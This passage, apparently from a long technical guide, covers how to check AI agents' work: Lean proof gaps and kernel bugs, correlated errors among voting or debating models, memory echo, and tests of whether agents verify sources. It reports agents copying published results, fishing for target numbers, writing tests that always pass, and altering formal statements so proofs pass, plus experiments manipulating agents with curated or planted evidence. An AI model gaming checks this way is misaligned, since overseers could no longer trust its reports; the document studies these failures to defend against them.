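Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper does. Of 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spheres. One result is that there are infinitely many "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary sphere in overall shape but not in smooth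 structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean checked a single example, which is enough to disprove the conjecture at issue but not to show that there are infinitely many.

Adding more checkers does not close the gap between what a proof establishes and what the text says about it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website reviewed the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, yet thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

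Confirming a statement can be a large job. The company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passed, because a wrong definition would probably have made the list wrong too, and then no proof could have succeeded. That reasoning works for a precise and complete list but not for a statement that an error would make easier to prove.

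A person who confirms the statement knows that the theorem is true, but not that the paper's written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. They also proved that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. Because that result is about all possible texts, it does not prevent a mathematician from checking one particular theorem.

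The remaining checks are more mechanical. A reader should confirm that the code runs on a current version of Lean and that the proof contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument. The proof must also use no extra axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, because one of them could be the theorem itself.

Finally, the kernel can have a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check. An outdated version of nanoda, a checker written separately by another programmer, also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so the current version would have caught the false proof. A third checker,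 lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design, so its agreement would have added no evidence here.

Lean's developers fixed the kernel within days. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command that rechecks a proof with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, along with a proof that this kernel can never accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, so the two kernels are not completely independent. Still, a false theorem would now have to get past several programs with different histories.

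### Code that only looks like a check

A program can print the expected number without calculating it. In early versions of the experiment by Kohler and colleagues, agents that could see the published results often copied them, so later versions blanked out the tables. The researchers also searched the agents' code for results that did not come from the data. An agent can check for this problem by changing the input. If it deletes half the people from the training-course data and the program still prints exactly 59 percent, somebody almost certainly typed the number in.

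This test misses an agent that tries several real analyses and keeps the one that matches. Alizadeh and colleagues give the example of a paper that reports an effect of 0.18 when its code produces 0.12. An agent told to match the paper could drop some respondents or change which factors it adjusts for until it reached 0.18. Every number would come from a genuine calculation. To prevent this, the agent should choose its analysis before it sees the target and report every version it runs.

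Programmers often check code with automated tests, which run it and compare its output with an expected answer. But some tests pass even when the code is wrong. Suppose an agent runs the faulty income program, saves the answer of $49,400 and writes a test that expects $49,400. That test will always pass, so it won't catch the mistake. A test that the average is above zero would miss it too.

A better test uses a case small enough to work out by hand. With incomes of $20,000 and $40,000 and one refusal, the average should be $30,000. The faulty program gives $353,332, so the test fails. The agent can also put a deliberate mistake into correct code and check that its tests catch it.

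Even a test that can fail will miss an error if the same model wrote both the program and the test from the same misunderstanding. For example, a model that mistakes the survey code 999,996 for a real income will include it both in the average its program computes and in the answer its test expects. Having another model write the test from the survey's documentation, without seeing the program, makes this less likely, although different models can share mistakes.

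Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, whoever wrote it, but it doesn't check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original theorem. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a model translating a theorem into Lean can change the theorem's meaning to get a version that passes. A mathematician should therefore settle the formal statement before the model starts on the proof, and confirm at the end that the model has not changed the statement or any definition it depends on.

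## When several AI agents agree

A developer who doubts one model's answer can collect more answers and take the most common one. The extra answers may come from the same model, other companies' models, or agents that talk to one another. As with the ten swimming-pool pages, agreement is weaker evidence when the answers are less independent.

### Sampling one model many times

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on each attempt. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced *self-consistency*, a method that uses this variation. The model works through a question repeatedly, for example up to 40 times, and a program takes the most common final answer. The method raised the score of Google's PaLM on school maths problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent, according to the textbook *The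 Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Another textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), explains why this can work. Different lines of sound reasoning lead to the same right answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10 percent of the time. A large vote will almost always be right, even though most attempts are wrong. But if the same misreading of the question leads the model to one wrong answer 40 percent of the time, a large vote will almost always be wrong. More samples identify the model's most common answer more reliably, but a misconception in the model affects all of them.

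*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples collected by 53 graduate students, with 50 samples per question. On a set of hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. GPT-4.1 had not been told to reason first, which may have raised the error rate. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompting it to reason step by step cut the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39 to 28 percent. These are old models, but a smaller check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 found similar overconfidence.

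Answers with more agreement were still right more often for every model and prompt tested. Ding considers agreement useful for deciding which questions should get more computing time, but not as a measure of confidence on its own.

### Different models, same wrong answer

Asking models from different companies should help if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Their best-known result is that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. That figure comes from only 71 of the models, on a Stanford leaderboard called Helm. In a larger set from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, the rate was lower but exceeded chance by more.

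| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Chance here means choosing at random among the wrong options. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, and most of the Hugging Face questions have nine. This baseline is easy to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But a shared mistake has the same effect on a vote whatever its cause.

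Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Shared errors also weaken review by a second model. When one model graded another, it marked the other's wrong answers as right if it made the same mistakes, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

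The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how reliable their agreement is. Suppose two models are each right on 70 percent of four-option questions. If their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right 94 percent of the time. If they choose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, the figure falls to 90 percent. If they also tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 20 percent of all questions instead of 9 percent, it falls to 83 percent.

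In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often models are wrong on the same questions. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for correlated reports, the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Overall, the panel scored 72.0 percent and its best member 71.8, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel.

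People disagreed about many of those sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But voting also fell short on legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote of 15 models scored 84 percent and the best single model scored 90.5. At least one model was right on 98 percent of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14 percent of them. Opening the relevant statute would give an agent a better way to choose between the answers.

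A vote also can't produce an answer that nobody gave. If there is a share β of questions that every model gets wrong, a vote among them can be right on at most 1 − β. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That is 5.2 percent, about 2.5 times the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such problems, a few errors in the answer key would change the result considerably. An agent that runs a calculation can exceed this limit, because the calculation may give an answer that none of the models proposed.

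### When agents debate

In *multi-agent debate*, each agent first answers alone. It then reads the other agents' answers and reasoning and may revise its own. After a few rounds, the agents vote. This is meant to let good arguments persuade agents that started with the wrong answer.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, using five copies of a small model and seven benchmarks. A single Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 72 percent, compared with 77 for a vote without debate and 74 for the best version of debate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62, 72 and 70. Debate could also replace correct answers with wrong ones. On arithmetic, a vote of Qwen agents was right 99 percent of the time, but after five rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers, the group was right only 67 percent of the time.

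To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as something like an urn of balls. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, six of them marked with the right answer. The agent reads five answers from agents with the same beliefs and, for each one, adds a ball marked with that answer. On average, three of the five are right, so nine of the fifteen balls now carry the right answer, which is still 60 percent. Chance may shift the belief in a particular debate towards the right answer or away from it, but the average belief stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

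The proof assumes that agents corroborate by repetition, counting one another's answers without judging the reasons. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents it alongside a proof that debate can beat the first vote under different assumptions. One way to improve debate is to give confident answers more weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that this moves the average towards the truth if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. Ding's results are a reason to check that agents meet this condition before weighting their answers.

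Agents may also give in to a majority that offers no evidence. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) took factual questions that a model had answered correctly alone and had three scripted peers state the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer on 8 percent of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 90 percent. Two other open models fell in between. When the researchers hid Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer, its rate rose to 89 percent.

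The researchers also examined the models' internal activity. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first identify the country as Spain. Some agents that had switched to the majority's answer still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer, though how often this happened varied greatly between models. A vote count after a debate may therefore include agents that adopted the group's answer while still holding information that contradicted it.

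### Many readers of one source

Agents can also make the same mistake because they read the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 1,090 rumours about six news events. For each rumour, five copies of a model read the same feed of social media posts. The posts were truthful and did not establish the rumour, but the researchers had assembled them to suggest it.

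When the five agents voted, they accepted 60 to 75 percent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model that saw both the original posts and the five agents' reports still accepted 58 to 70 percent. In one case, posts placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. All five agents and the judge accepted that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths.

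The feeds were built to mislead, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary news. They do show that giving a reviewer the source is not enough if the reviewer doesn't check whether it supports the claim. Hu and colleagues tested a monitor that checked whether any single post directly established the claim. Telling agents the result raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. But the monitor found such a post for only 39 percent of the non-rumour comparison claims, so an agent that required one would reject many sound claims.

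Bara measured how much false confidence extra readers can create. Copies of a small model each read the same memo about an invented company and estimated its revenue from three figures, which were somewhat inaccurate, as real evidence often is. A program then combined the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95 percent of the time. The range did so 94 percent of the time with one estimate but only 26 percent of the time with 32, because the program narrowed the range as though the estimates came from 32 different memos.

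A second program that allowed for the shared memo did much better, with ranges that contained the truth 85 to 94 percent of the time. It still fell short largely because the readers tended to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.72. For revenues that averaged 500, averaging 32 readings cut the typical error only from about 96 to 87. If the readers' mistakes had been unrelated, it would have fallen to about 52. When the program also allowed for shared mistakes, its ranges contained the truth 94 to 95 percent of the time. The test used one small model and artificial memos, so the correlation may be different elsewhere.

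### How an agent's own notes become support

Even a single agent can make one source look like several. Many agents keep notes between sessions, search them when a new question arrives, and save a summary of the result. Suppose an agent notes the newsletter's claim that 38 percent of pools closed. Each time it looks up that note and saves a summary, it adds another record of the 38 percent figure. If it later recounts the register and saves 24 percent, that one correction will be outnumbered by notes that all come from the newsletter.

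Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested this with 190 questions and four memory systems. They stored an old answer, searched for it six times, and then added a verified correction. If the system only read its memory during those searches, the final answers were right 98 percent of the time. If it saved a reworded record after each search, accuracy fell to between 64 and 68 percent, and the model repeated the old answer to about a fifth of the questions. Another 30 searches without saving barely made the old records less prominent.

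Their remedy is to label every record with its original source and link it to the record it came from. The system then shows the model at most one record per source, leaves out old records that a verified correction has replaced, and instructs the model to prefer verified facts. The old records stay in storage for inspection. Across histories with and without the extra records, this raised accuracy from 82.5 to 92.0 percent with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2 to 91.6 percent with Kimi K2.6.

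Lineage alone did not produce that gain. With only the grouping by source and the filter on old records, DeepSeek scored 63.7 percent, worse than with no remedy. Its score rose to 91.2 percent when the system also supplied the verified answer. In a separate test where the correction was missing or unreliable, the full remedy lowered accuracy from 37.8 to 21.2 percent. An agent still needs good evidence to replace the false support that the remedy removes.

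The benchmark supplied the lineage labels. A working agent would have to record them itself, but this should be easier than tracing web pages because the agent makes the copies. *ECHO* (2026) describes a memory system that stores the record of events separately from later interpretations. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proposes checking a new note against the original history and not counting earlier notes from that history as independent evidence.

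### Agents that hold different evidence

Adding agents helps when they bring more evidence. When Bara gave 16 readers the same memo and treated their reports as independent, the resulting range contained the true revenue 40 percent of the time. When each reader had a separate memo about the company, the same method succeeded 93 percent of the time, as often as the program that tracked the sources.

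Using different models can help too. Chen found that a group of models whose errors were less correlated beat repeated sampling of one model of similar quality. Agents running the same model could get the same benefit by using different tools. One agent might read the swimming newsletter while another recounts the register and a third telephones some of the pools.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, August 2026) studied groups that could succeed only by sharing what they knew. In each of 120 stories, people move an object several times, and each of five agents knows only part of the sequence. The agents exchange testimony, discuss it for three rounds and say where they think the object ended up. The researchers ran every story with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5, and always counted the votes of the same four agents.

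Before the agents shared anything, no group had a majority for the true location. After an honest discussion, 72.5 percent of groups did, but only 14.2 percent did when the fifth agent gave false evidence. Some of that drop was reasonable, because an honest agent had also seen the last move, and a group with two conflicting witnesses may be right to answer "unknown". But in about half of the 309 runs without a majority for the true location, a majority chose the false one.

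Most of the damage came when the agents first read the false testimony, before any discussion. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the fifth agent left after testifying. Groups found the true location in 93 of 120 stories when that agent had contributed nothing, and in 37 when it had given false testimony. The honest agents kept citing the testimony to one another, so the same piece of evidence could reach an agent through several speakers.

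Yan and colleagues also added three observers to the discussion who had seen none of the moves. Majorities for the false location fell by 90 percent, but majorities for the true location also fell. The observers made the groups more cautious, but they had no evidence of their own about where the object was.

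## Testing whether an agent checked a claim

An agent can give the right answer without looking at the evidence, and so can a group of agents that agree. A developer who wants agents to check claims therefore needs a test that shows whether they did, beyond counting right answers to ordinary questions.

### Two methods with the same score

Suppose the most common answer on the web is right for 95 of 100 questions. An agent that always gives the most common answer scores 95. An agent that works out every answer from the primary source, using a method that is right 95 percent of the time, also scores about 95.

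The counting agent misses all five questions where most pages are wrong, while the checking agent should get four or five of them right. But the checking agent also makes about five mistakes on the other 95 questions, where the counting agent makes none. More questions of the same kind would not help much, because most pages are wrong for only one in twenty. The tester has to create such cases deliberately.

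A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have ignored the primary source or misread it.

### Changing the source and leaving the copies alone

To build a better test from the swimming-pool question, the tester writes a small private web for the agent to search. It contains pages reporting that 38 percent of pools closed for good, and the register that anyone can use to recount the closures. The tester then makes several versions, changing how many pages repeat the figure, how many separate counts those pages are based on, and whether a recount from the register gives the same figure.

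| Pages that say 38% | Separate counts behind them | Recount of the register | Counting agent | Checking agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 38% | 38%, fairly confident | 38%, confident |
| 10 | 1 | 38% | 38%, very confident | 38%, confident |
| 2 | 1 | 24% | 38%, fairly confident | 24%, confident |
| 10 | 1 | 24% | 38%, very confident | 24%, confident |
| 10 | 1 | Register unavailable | 38%, very confident | 38% according to one newsletter, unconfirmed |
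| 10 | 5 | Register unavailable | 38%, very confident | 38%, confident |

The five separate counts might come from five groups that each telephoned the pools. If all the pages copy one newsletter, going from two pages to ten should not change the agent's answer or its confidence. Changing the dates in the register should change its answer, even though every page still has the 38 percent figure. When the register is unavailable, only the agent's confidence can show whether it noticed how many separate counts the pages were based on.

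The table deliberately omits the case in which five independent counts give 38 percent and the register gives 24, because the register itself might be wrong and an agent could defend either figure. A tester can learn from how the agent investigates the conflict, but shouldn't mark one answer as correct.

The tester should score the versions in pairs. For a true-or-false claim, the agent sees the same ten pages in two separate sessions, once with a register that supports them and once with a register that contradicts them. It earns credit only if it is right both times. An agent that always believes the pages or always rejects them scores zero. Random guessing scores 25 percent. An agent whose check is right 95 percent of the time scores about 90 percent, because 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.

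The planted errors should also make some registers' figures higher than those on the pages and others lower. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), models looked for security flaws in code and received evidence from a program that analyses code without running it. The models could have checked this evidence against the code, but whether they did depended on whether the evidence suggested the code was safe or unsafe. A test with only one kind of false evidence would not have shown that difference.

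The tester should record each answer and its stated confidence, along with which pages the agent opened, what code it ran, which file the code read and what the code printed. A page that only appeared in the search results doesn't count as opened.

The most informative result is whether the answer changes when only the register changes. If the agent opened the register and its answer changed to match, the check almost certainly affected the answer. If it opened the register and still answered 38 percent, it misread or ignored the data. If the answer changed to match but the agent never opened the register, that suggests a fault in the test, such as another page that reveals the new figure.

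Agents also change their answers by chance, so the tester should run each version several times. If two identical runs give different answers 10 percent of the time, then answers that differ 12 percent of the time after a change to the register are only weak evidence that the change had an effect.

### When only the citations change

A test by Jiao and colleagues covers the part of this design that varies the number of evidence roots. It used 100 pairs of page sets, all neutrally worded. The two sets in each pair differed only in two citations, which gave the pages either one origin or two independent ones.

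The table shows how many times out of 100 a model called the claim established. The last column shows how often the model identified the single origin when the researchers asked for it directly.

| Model | Established, one origin | Established, two origins | Identified the single origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 | 100 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 | 91 |
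| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 59 |

A tester can't tell whether a model checked a claim just by asking it about its sources. GPT-4.1 identified the sources' single origin in 91 sets and called the claim established in 89, so it did both in at least 80.

A small difference between the first two columns does not prove that a model ignored the citations. One model might accept any claim with a single neutral source, and another might require three roots before calling a claim established. Neither model's answer would change when the number of roots went from one to two. A tester should therefore compare results for more than two different numbers of roots.

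A test can also be too easy if its weak sources are worded as guesses, because it then mostly measures whether the model notices that wording. In the main LaunderBench scenarios, where the original page was often worded this way, Haiku called only 2 of 100 weak claims established and Sonnet none. With neutral wording, Haiku accepted 68 claims that had a single origin and Sonnet accepted 53. When Jiao and colleagues rewrote the original pages as unverified guesses, no model called more than 4 claims in 100 established, even with two independent origins.

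### One publisher or several

In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) varied the number of publishers instead. An agent running Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, prepared briefs about a fictional event or a set of resources. It received three reports and another agent's private assessment, and had to decide whether the evidence verified a claim, such as the event's date. In the versions below, the claim was false and the evidence did not support it. The agent could always see where the reports came from.

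| Three reports shown to the agent | Unsupported claims marked as verified |
|---|---|
| Reports from several publishers that depended on one source | 78.3% (47 of 60) |
| Different reports from one publisher | 75.0% (45 of 60) |
| One report repeated | 75.0% (45 of 60) |

The agent checked claims poorly and accepted at least three-quarters of those it should have left unverified. It was right in all 60 cases where a claim was true and had independent support, but that is easy for an agent that accepts most claims.

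The experiment found no effect of publisher count. The gap between 78.3 and 75.0 percent is two cases out of 60, which could easily be chance. For event briefs, the agent marked every unsupported claim as verified even with one publisher, so more publishers could not raise the rate. Both extra cases came from the 30 resource briefs, where the number of claims marked as verified rose from 15 to 17. A better test would use claims that the agent sometimes rejects, so the rate could rise or fall.

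The experiment also cannot show whether more copies are more persuasive, because the agent saw three reports in every version. Boots cautions that the result does not show effective checking. The number of publishers would not affect a perfect checker, but it would not affect an agent that believes whatever it reads either. Only the high rate of false verification shows that this agent was more like the second.

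### Varying how many documents support each answer

Other tests give the competing answers different amounts of support. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions. Each question has one to three right answers, because a name can refer to different people or things. For example, Michael Jordan the basketball player was born in 1963 and Michael Jordan the professor in 1956. One to three documents support each right answer. The researchers added up to two documents in which they replaced the right answer with a false one, such as 1998, and up to two that were irrelevant or of poor quality.

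A model earned credit only if it gave every right answer and no false one. With all the documents in its prompt, Llama 3.3 70B met this standard on 32.6 percent of the questions and GPT-4o-mini on 25 percent. Both models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

Two smaller experiments, each with 200 questions, come closer to testing whether models count sources. In the first, every document was accurate and each question had two right answers. One answer always had one supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. A correct response always included both answers, but accuracy fell by up to 8 percent as the support became more uneven. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models favouring the answer with more documents and leaving out the other.

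In the second experiment, one document supported each right answer, and the researchers added one to three documents supporting a false one. Accuracy fell by 46 percent when the model read all the documents together. This drop is harder to interpret because the model had no primary source to open, so it could reject the false answer only by relying on what it had learned in training or on something odd in the text. RAMDocs also doesn't specify which documents share an evidence root, so its scoring can't credit a model for discounting copies.

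Counting sources that agree can be a good strategy on RAMDocs, where an average question comes with 3.84 documents that support a right answer and 1.70 that are false or unhelpful. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses RAMDocs to test ways of scoring documents before a model answers. One of its prompts is an instruction to find the majority position among the documents and adjust each document's score by up to two points, rewarding majority support and recent information. A system could improve its RAMDocs score this way without examining where any document came from.

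*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested systems that run many searches and write a report. The researchers added misleading documents to the pages the systems could retrieve, varying the documents' style and the authority of the institutions they appeared to come from. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion, so a system could mention or refute the claim without penalty. Before the test, five models with web search had each classified all of these documents as misleading, so a system that tried to verify them could have rejected them.

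In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial web and planted a single false article at a chosen position in the search results. The agents did little extra searching and their accuracy collapsed, although they could open as many truthful articles as they liked. A test that varied only the number of copies of the false article would have missed this failure, because it occurs with just one article.

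The simulated search tool in *DeepStress* (2026) gives testers control over more of the search. It writes a new document for each query and sets three properties separately: whether the website looks trustworthy, whether the document is relevant and whether its facts are right. The tool can therefore put a false claim on a reputable site or a true one on a site from a list of misleading websites. To tell checking from counting with such a tool, a tester would also have to control how many documents trace back to the same original source and let the agent open that source.

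### When more than one citation is correct

Many tests that record an agent's citations accept only the location that an annotator marked, but the same fact may appear elsewhere. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem within long documents. One question asks for the highest share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in earlier elections. The annotator marked a chart on page 7 that gives the answer, 92 percent, but the figure also appears in the text of page 7 and twice on page 34. If a system cites page 34, the test counts the citation as wrong even though the evidence is good.

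Of 154 questions from one benchmark, 19.5 percent had at least one such copy outside the marked location. The true share is probably higher, because a language model did the annotation and two human reviewers found copies it had missed in 2 of the 15 questions they checked.

These copies distort scores. On 46 questions with a copy on another page, the word-matching method BM25 ranked a marked page first 19.6 percent of the time and any page with the needed fact first 43.5 percent of the time. When Yuan and colleagues stopped penalising systems on a second benchmark for citing a copy in place of the marked passage, one of the 91 systems rose from 20th place to 4th, and another fell from 10th to 21st.

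Copies also interfere with tests that remove a source to see whether the answer depended on it. GPT-6.1 Sol had correctly answered 32 of the questions that had copies. When the researchers hid the marked location, it still answered 94 percent of them correctly, because it could use a copy. When they hid every copy they knew of, it answered 53 percent correctly. Those remaining correct answers may have come from copies the annotator missed or from what the model learned in training.

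The remedy is to list every location that establishes the fact and calculate

precision = cited locations that establish the fact / all cited locations

If a system cites four passages and three of them contain the fact, its precision is 0.75, even if the annotator marked only one.

On the web, a tester should give an agent's citations a second score. A blog that repeats the newsletter's figure is good evidence of what the newsletter reported, but citing it does not show that the agent counted the pools again. The tester should treat an official mirror of the register as equal to the original and record the blog as a copy.

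The tester must change every mirror and archived file as well as the register. Otherwise an agent could carefully recount the pools from an old file, answer 38 percent and appear not to have checked.

### Answers the model already knows

An agent may give the right answer because it saw the test or the fact in training. Jiao and colleagues tested for this by asking models their questions without any pages and telling them to guess. Nineteen models gave 11 matching answers in 1,900 attempts, and nine of those were coincidental matches on a single common word, such as "fermented". Claude Opus, which had written the scenarios, matched 4 out of 100, including three values it had invented. Developers should therefore be careful about testing a model on questions that the model wrote.

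Recent facts are another safeguard. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before the question was written. These questions work only until developers train new models on data from that period.

Changing the register protects the test for longer, because a memorised figure can match only one version. This works best with invented subjects, since a well-informed model might reasonably conclude that the register was fake if a tester altered a famous statistic.

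### Searches that do not affect the answer

A long list of searches can look like careful work even if the results didn't affect the answer. The Decoder reports that in a study by Fan and colleagues, more than half of the agents' queries came from their own reasoning rather than from anything they had found. When relevant evidence appeared, the agents used it less than a third of the time.

A query based on the agent's own guess can be a sensible way to test that guess. But a tester can't tell from the log whether the agent would have accepted a result that contradicted the guess. The tester can find out by changing the register and checking whether the agent's answer changes to match.

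An agent also can't use a source it never finds. When Jiao and colleagues tried a simulated search tool, the agents' searches never retrieved the weak original page. A tester can distinguish failures to find evidence from failures to use it by running each question twice. In one run the agent has to search, and in the other it receives the documents, as the judges tested by Metales and colleagues did. An agent that answers correctly only when it receives the register needs to search better, while one that still repeats the pages' figure after receiving the register has trouble using evidence.

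### Signs that give a test away

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would on the web. All the pages in LaunderBench have addresses ending in ".example", which is reserved for illustrations. Claude Sonnet withheld the label "established" from 20 of 96 well-supported claims, and in 13 of those cases it cited the placeholder addresses. It was right to find them suspicious, but its caution does little to show how it would treat the same evidence on real websites.

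More realistic addresses would solve that problem, but the test would then contain believable false pages. The tester would have to keep those pages off the public web, where other search tools could pick them up as they picked up Ray's invented Google update.

The instructions can also reveal what the tester is measuring. Jiao and colleagues normally told models to state how well established the answer was and to be accurate about the strength of the evidence. They then repeated the test on four models with a prompt that only asked the question. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet still called none of the 100 weak claims established, but GPT-4.1-mini called 82 established, up from 74. When one page carried an explicit warning about the source, GPT-4o-mini called 4 of 100 claims established under the normal instructions and 28 when given only the question.

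## Training models to respond only to new evidence

Notes about shared sources are an unreliable remedy, because some models ignore them and others overreact. Another option is to train the model itself until it handles copies correctly. Huang and colleagues designed a method for this called *Latent Quotient Evidence Training*, or LQET. (In mathematics, a quotient groups together things that count as equivalent. Here, two sets of reports are equivalent if they have the same evidence roots.)

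LQET has two goals. The model should give the same probability whenever the evidence roots are the same, and a new root should shift the answer's log-odds by the same amount no matter how many copies came before it.

### One valve and four transcripts

The training material consists of short prompts, called transcripts, grouped into families. Transcripts in the same family share a question and background and differ only in the reports they contain.

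In one of Huang and colleagues' prompts, the model has to judge whether a valve is open, given a starting probability of 65 percent. The prompt also lists how often each person's past measurements were right. Ava, who has 8 correct measurements and 2 incorrect ones, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and, without measuring anything, also reports that the valve is open.

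Adding one to each of Ava's counts, as in the earlier formula for uncertain reliability, gives an expected reliability of 9/12, or 75 percent. Ava's report therefore multiplies the odds by 9/3 = 3, while Cleo's copy leaves them unchanged. Now suppose that Dara, with 6 correct and 3 incorrect, makes a separate check and also finds the valve open. That multiplies the odds by 7/4 = 1.75. The four main transcripts in the family then have these targets:

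| Transcript | Evidence roots | Correct log-odds | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava's check | 1 | 1.718 | 84.8% |
| Ava's check and Cleo's copy | 1 | 1.718 | 84.8% |
| Ava's check and Dara's check | 2 | 2.277 | 90.7% |
| Ava's check, Cleo's copy and Dara's check | 2 | 2.277 | 90.7% |

Dara's check adds 0.560 to the log-odds with or without Cleo's copy. A model that mistook the copy for a second check as good as Ava's would give a probability of 94.4 percent before Dara reported anything.

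Some other transcripts in the family add two new measurements, separately or together, and one of these transcripts reverses their order. Others add a second measurement by the same person, a measurement that contradicts the first, or one that is irrelevant to the question. In two more, the same author reports the same result, but in one the author copies an earlier report and in the other the author makes a new measurement.

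### Four penalties

Huang and colleagues compared the scores that a model gave to YES and NO as its next word, instead of having it write out a probability. The difference between the two scores is the model's log-odds, which training can adjust directly.

Training reduces a *loss*, a number that is larger when the model's answers are worse. The LQET loss has four parts:

L = L_task + 4 L_inv + 2 L_update + L_order

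| Part | What it penalises | Checks per family |
|---|---|---|
| L_task | A probability that differs from the correct one | 7 transcripts |
| L_inv | Any change in the answer after a copy or an irrelevant measurement | 4 comparisons |
| L_update | A response to a new root that is larger or smaller than Bayes' rule requires, including after copies | 3 comparisons |
| L_order | A different answer when two new measurements appear in reverse order | 1 comparison |

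A model could avoid the second penalty by never changing its answer, but the first and third would then rise. Each part is an average, so its weight is split evenly among its comparisons. Each of the four comparisons in L_inv has a weight of 1, and each of the three in L_update has a weight of two-thirds, so copies don't count four times as much as everything else.

For the last three parts, the penalty for an error of u in log-odds is u²/2 if |u| is at most 0.25, and 0.25 × (|u| − 0.125) if it is larger. If Cleo's copy raises the model's log-odds by 1.10, the penalty is 0.24, whereas u²/2 would give 0.60. The smaller penalty keeps a few very large errors from dominating the training.

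### What the training changed

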